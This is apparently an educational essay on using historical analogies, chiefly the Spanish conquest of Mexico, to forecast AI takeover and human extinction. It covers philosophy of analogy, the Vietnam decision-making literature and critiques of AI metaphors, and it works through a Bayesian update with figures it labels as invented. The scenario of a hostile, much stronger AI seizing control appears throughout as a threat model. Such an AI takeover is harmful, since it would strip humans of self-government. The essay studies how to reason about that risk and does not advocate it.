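| Positive | The Aztecs couldn't tell what the newcomers would be able to do. | Developers can't fully predict what a new system will be able to do. |
| Negative | The Aztecs had no part in making the Spaniards what they were. | People build and train AI systems. |
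| Negative | The Spaniards brought smallpox without meaning to. | Software doesn't carry infections. |
| Neutral | The Spaniards wanted gold, land and labour. | Nobody knows what it would want, if anything. |
| Neutral | The Spaniards always needed local workers. | It might or might not learn to do without people. |

The neutral rows matter most, because forecasting by analogy means filling them in from the left-hand column. For example, if we assume that an AI would want our resources because Cortés wanted gold, we have assumed what we were trying to find out.

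Counting the similarities between two cases doesn't help much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the search for life on Mars. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so perhaps simple organisms live on Mars. Mars is freezing today, which makes it more like Antarctica than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold is bad for life, so the closer likeness makes life on Mars less probable.

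A difference can be irrelevant too. The psychologist Dedre Gentner defines an analogy as the same system of relations among different things, whether or not the things themselves are similar (Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*). So someone who objects that Cortés was a man and an AI is software has to explain why being software would change a relation that mattered in Mexico, such as the conquerors' dependence on the people they ruled.

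### Finding the cause

Hesse thought that in a good analogy, the shared features must be causally connected to the outcome in the familiar case. She also thought the analogy fails if the new case lacks something essential to that connection. The philosopher Paul Bartha proposes a similar test that begins by stating the connection explicitly, so that critics know which differences would defeat the analogy.

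Whether the conquest of Mexico is a good analogy for AI depends on why Cortés won. If he won because the Aztecs had many local enemies, the analogy holds, since companies and governments are rivals too. If he won because of smallpox, it holds only if the AI could make or obtain a pathogen. Historians still argue about how much each cause contributed, so a forecaster should be at least as uncertain.

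An analogy can be good even when the causes behind it are unknown. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory. He knew that metal points attract electricity and guessed that they would attract lightning too, though he couldn't explain why the twelve properties should make this likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses his guess to argue that Hesse's requirement is too strict. But Franklin could test his guess with a metal rod, and he ended his list with "Let the experiment be made." We can't run a trial of human extinction, so we have to rely much more on understanding the causes in advance.

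### Korea or Dien Bien Phu?

Political scientists have long argued about whether leaders reason from history or only use it to defend what they have already decided. *Analogies at War* (Khong, 1992) uses declassified documents and interviews with senior officials to argue that President Lyndon Johnson's advisers did reason from history in 1965, when his government decided to bomb North Vietnam and then to send ground troops to the South.

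Three precedents mattered most. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and he soon wanted more. In Korea, American troops had fought off a communist invasion from the north. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese forces had defeated the French. Korea suggested that American troops could save South Vietnam, but also that invading North Vietnam might bring China into the war, as invading North Korea had in 1950. This helps explain why Johnson escalated gradually.

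George Ball, the under secretary of state, listed ways Vietnam differed from Korea. South Korea had a stable government and the support of the United Nations, and its enemy had openly sent an army across the border. South Vietnam's governments kept falling, and much of the war was against guerrillas. Ball thought the French defeat in Vietnam was the better guide. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, replied with his own list of differences, arguing that the United States, unlike France, was not a colonial power and did not have a divided public at home.

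Both men listed differences, but each used his list against the precedent he disliked. Ball's warning held up better. Being a former colony did not help the United States much in Vietnam, and its public also became bitterly divided. A list of differences is useful only if the differences could change the outcome and you test your own analogy as hard as your opponent's.

Khong blames psychology for much of the trouble with historical analogies. *Afghanistanization* (Hornstein 2021), a study of how the Obama administration compared Afghanistan with Vietnam, quotes his remark that decision makers choose analogies "on the basis of superficial similarities". They also favour cases that come easily to mind, and few have time to choose more carefully. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis* describes President Kennedy as exceptional because he drew on a serious history of how the First World War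 began when he handled the Cuban Missile Crisis. Most officials rely on history they have passively picked up.

Khong's evidence comes from a war that ended badly for the United States, so we can't use it to estimate how often leaders misuse history. Leaders whose decisions turned out well may have relied on equally superficial analogies and been luckier.

### Why not a golden retriever?

Matthew Barnett, the AI researcher who stressed the role of disease in the Spanish conquests, dislikes most analogies for AI risk. One that he criticises compares training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but maul its owner as an adult. Barnett asks why nobody chooses a golden retriever instead. Either animal can illustrate what might happen when we raise a mind unlike our own, but neither shows which result is more likely, and he suspects that people choose the animal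 to suit their conclusion.

He accepts that analogies can explain an unfamiliar idea or convey how someone pictures the future. He counts them as arguments only when they serve as examples in a reference class, and even then he considers them weak until someone has searched for all the relevant cases. He would rather people argued directly about how AI systems work and how developers will train them.

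Barnett expected people to gradually shape AI systems to fit into human society, and he called this a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends. One of his readers replied that this was also reasoning from the past, only with a less visible comparison. Nobody can inspect the systems in question directly, because nobody has built them. Another reader suggested presenting a plausible rival alongside your own analogy and explaining why yours fits better. A rival to the Cortés analogy might be a civil service, which knows more than the ministers it serves and carries out most of their decisions, but seldom overthrows them.

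The conquest analogy has many rivals. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (2023), Matthijs Maas collects 55 ways of describing AI and sorts them into five groups: what AI is, how it works, how we relate to it, what people use it for, and what side effects it has. His list includes a brain, an alien, a slave, a weapon and a pollutant. It doesn't include a conqueror, though "alien" and "successor" come close. Dozens of studies of AI metaphors have appeared since then, according to Making Science Public (2025).

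Maas recommends asking what other comparisons we could have made and which features our chosen one hides. He reports an experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured tougher policing more often than people who read about it as a "virus", though most of the "virus" readers still preferred law and order. He thinks a metaphor can be more or less suitable for some purpose, but can't really be wrong. That is sensible advice for someone choosing how to regulate AI, but someone who uses an analogy to predict what will happen can make a false prediction.

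### Possible is not the same as likely

Barnett's objection is strongest against people who treat an analogy as if it settled a probability. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* distinguishes using an analogy to suggest that something might be true from using it to support the belief that it is true. An analogy that is useful for suggesting a possibility may still be weak evidence for it.

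An example comes from Beard, Rowe and Fox's 2020 review of how researchers put numbers on existential risk, *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*. David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risks, asked experts on infectious disease about the chance of a natural disease killing a billion people. They doubted that it could happen. He pointed out that other natural events can be catastrophic and asked for a fundamental reason why a disease could not be. Most were then willing to discuss what such a disease would have to be like. Only one still called it impossible, now on the grounds that public health measures would always be sufficient.

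The comparison with other natural disasters removed a mistaken certainty, but the experts still had to think about diseases to get a probability. Cortés's conquest can likewise correct someone who thinks that a small force could never take over a large society. Someone who already puts the chance of an AI takeover at 5 per cent accepts that one is possible, and should change that figure only if the conquest is evidence about how likely a takeover is.

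### Peoples who kept or regained their independence

A fair search would include peoples who met a much stronger society and went on governing themselves. They are easy to find:

- The Mapuche of southern Chile drove the Spanish out of most of their territory after 1598 and agreed a treaty with them in 1641. They stayed independent until Chile and Argentina conquered them in the late nineteenth century.
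- Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion in 1896. Italy occupied the country from 1936 to 1941, but Ethiopia then regained its independence.
- Siam, now Thailand, gave up land to Britain and France but kept its own king and government.
- The US Army marched thousands of Navajo into captivity in 1864. Four years later they negotiated their return to part of their homeland, where they govern the largest reservation in the United States.

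These peoples succeeded for different reasons. The Mapuche learned to fight on horseback and had no capital or emperor for the Spanish to seize. Ethiopia had bought modern rifles. Siam was useful to Britain and France as a buffer between their empires. The Navajo had little military power left by 1868, but keeping them captive had become expensive. Before taking comfort from any of these cases, we need to ask whether people facing a powerful AI would have time to copy its advantages, or anything to bargain with.

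The Mapuche also show why we should fix the time period before we begin. They are a counterexample if we stop in 1850 but not if we stop in 1900. Choosing only peoples who held out is as misleading as choosing only those who didn't. It would be better to first set a rule for which peoples to include, such as all those that fought Spanish forces in the Americas before 1600, and then record every outcome.

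### One update in full

Suppose the claim is that a much stronger party usually destroys a weaker one when their aims conflict. "Destroys" here means political destruction, in which the weaker party loses the power to govern itself. The figures below are invented to illustrate the method.

Suppose the claim starts with a 10 per cent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that 60 per cent of such encounters end in political destruction if the claim is true, and 30 per cent if it is false. Each conquest is then twice as probable if the claim is true, so its likelihood ratio is 2.

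Our evidence is the Spanish conquests of Hispaniola, Mexico and Peru. If we treat them as three independent pieces of evidence, we multiply the odds by 2 three times:

1/9 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8/9, which is a probability of 8 ÷ 17, or 47 per cent

If we treat them as one piece of evidence, we multiply only once:

1/9 × 2 = 2/9, which is a probability of 2 ÷ 11, or 18 per cent

The lower figure is much closer to the truth. One empire carried out all three conquests within about 40 years, using the same weapons and bringing the same diseases. Many of the men who invaded Mexico came from Spain's Caribbean colonies, and Pizarro seems to have copied Cortés. Spain's success in Peru is not very surprising once we know it had conquered Mexico, whether or not stronger parties usually destroy weaker ones.

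Cases like these may still add some evidence. Suppose that, after learning about Hispaniola, we would expect each later conquest with a probability of 90 per cent if the claim is true and 85 per cent if it is false. The ratio for each is 0.90 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.06. Hispaniola and the two later conquests together give a ratio of about 2.24, which raises the probability to 20 per cent, compared with 18 per cent from Hispaniola alone.

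Counterexamples lower the combined likelihood ratio. If the claim is true, 40 per cent of weaker parties keep their self-government, and if it is false, 70 per cent do, so each party that kept it has a likelihood ratio of 40 ÷ 70, or 0.57. The Mapuche and the Ethiopians can reasonably be counted separately because they lived on different continents and won their most famous victories about 300 years apart.

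| Counterexamples added | Conquests treated as independent | Conquests treated as one piece of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 18% |
| One | 34% | 11% |
| Two | 22% | 7% |

If we count the conquests as one piece of evidence, two counterexamples leave the claim less probable than it was at the start. This shows how easily a short list of examples can push an estimate in either direction. It doesn't show that stronger parties are harmless, because we chose the cases by hand and a full survey might contain many more conquests.

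These percentages are also not the chance that a weaker party will lose its independence next time. That could happen whether or not the claim is true, so we have to include both possibilities. Before any evidence, the chance is:

0.10 × 60% + 0.90 × 30% = 33 per cent

When we raise the claim's probability from 10 to 18 per cent, the same calculation gives a forecast of about 35 per cent for the next encounter. The claim's probability almost doubles, but the forecast rises by only two percentage points.

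To get from there to the risk of human extinction, we also need the chance that a hostile and much stronger AI appears, and the chance that everyone dies after it takes control. If these are 20 and 10 per cent, the risk of extinction rises only from 0.66 to 0.71 per cent.

### How much to trust the numbers

Treating related things as independent can also make an estimate too low. The blogger titotal recalls in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver imagined six stages and gave Trump a 50 per cent chance of surviving each, and 0.5^6 is about 1.6 per cent. But a candidate who survives one stage is probably stronger than he looked, so his chances in the next stage go up. Anyone who divides an AI takeover into many steps and multiplies their probabilities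 could make the same mistake.

The starting figure may be even less reliable. titotal also describes a survey in which members of the public put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent. Researchers then showed people examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to give the risk as "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 15 million. A likelihood ratio of 2 would raise the first figure to about 10 per cent and the second to 1 in 7.5 million.

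Publishing the likelihood ratio separately from the final estimate helps readers who would have started from a different figure, because they can apply the ratio to their own. Beard and colleagues describe a similar method, in which assessors record how much each piece of evidence changes their view and leave out what they believed beforehand. They found that nobody had yet used it well in the study of existential risk.

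Their review covers 67 estimates of 13 kinds of hazard. They rated each method on its rigour, its handling of uncertainty, its usefulness and how easy it is for a small team to apply. Extrapolating from past events scored low on everything except ease of use. About 45 per cent of the sources relied at least partly on opinion, including every source on AI. In one case, two groups used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

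The 2020 review rated Bayesian networks more highly. These are diagrams of how each event changes the probability of others. In a network for the Spanish conquests, "people have no resistance to smallpox" would be a single box with arrows to Hispaniola, Mexico and Peru, so nobody could accidentally count it three times. But someone still has to supply a probability for every arrow, and with so little evidence the result can depend heavily on guesses. When the review came out, nobody had applied such a network directly to existential risk.

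The ratings are informal judgements. The more worrying finding is that researchers kept repeating poor estimates, some of them discredited, when better ones were available. An invented figure such as our 10 per cent could spread the same way if someone quoted it without the word "illustrative".

### Common errors

- **Choosing only famous disasters.** People overestimate dangers that are easy to recall, such as shark attacks, and almost everyone has heard of Cortés. Donato (2024), in *A Framework for Foresight*, compares policymakers who misuse history to a drunkard who uses a lamppost "for support rather than illumination". If you can't name a single failed expedition, you haven't searched for long enough.
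- **Counting one cause several times.** Someone who lists 50 peoples whom smallpox devastated has mostly found out about smallpox. If one fact would explain most of the list, the list is close to being a single case.
- **Moving from conquest to extinction without an argument.** Anyone who cites the fall of an empire as evidence of extinction risk needs to explain why nobody would survive this time.
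- **Using a people's suffering only as an illustration.** A writer who mentions the Moriori just to frighten readers about the future has little reason to find out what became of them. This is disrespectful, and it also leads to bad forecasts, since anyone who relied on the World Economic Forum's article would have recorded a surviving people as extinct.
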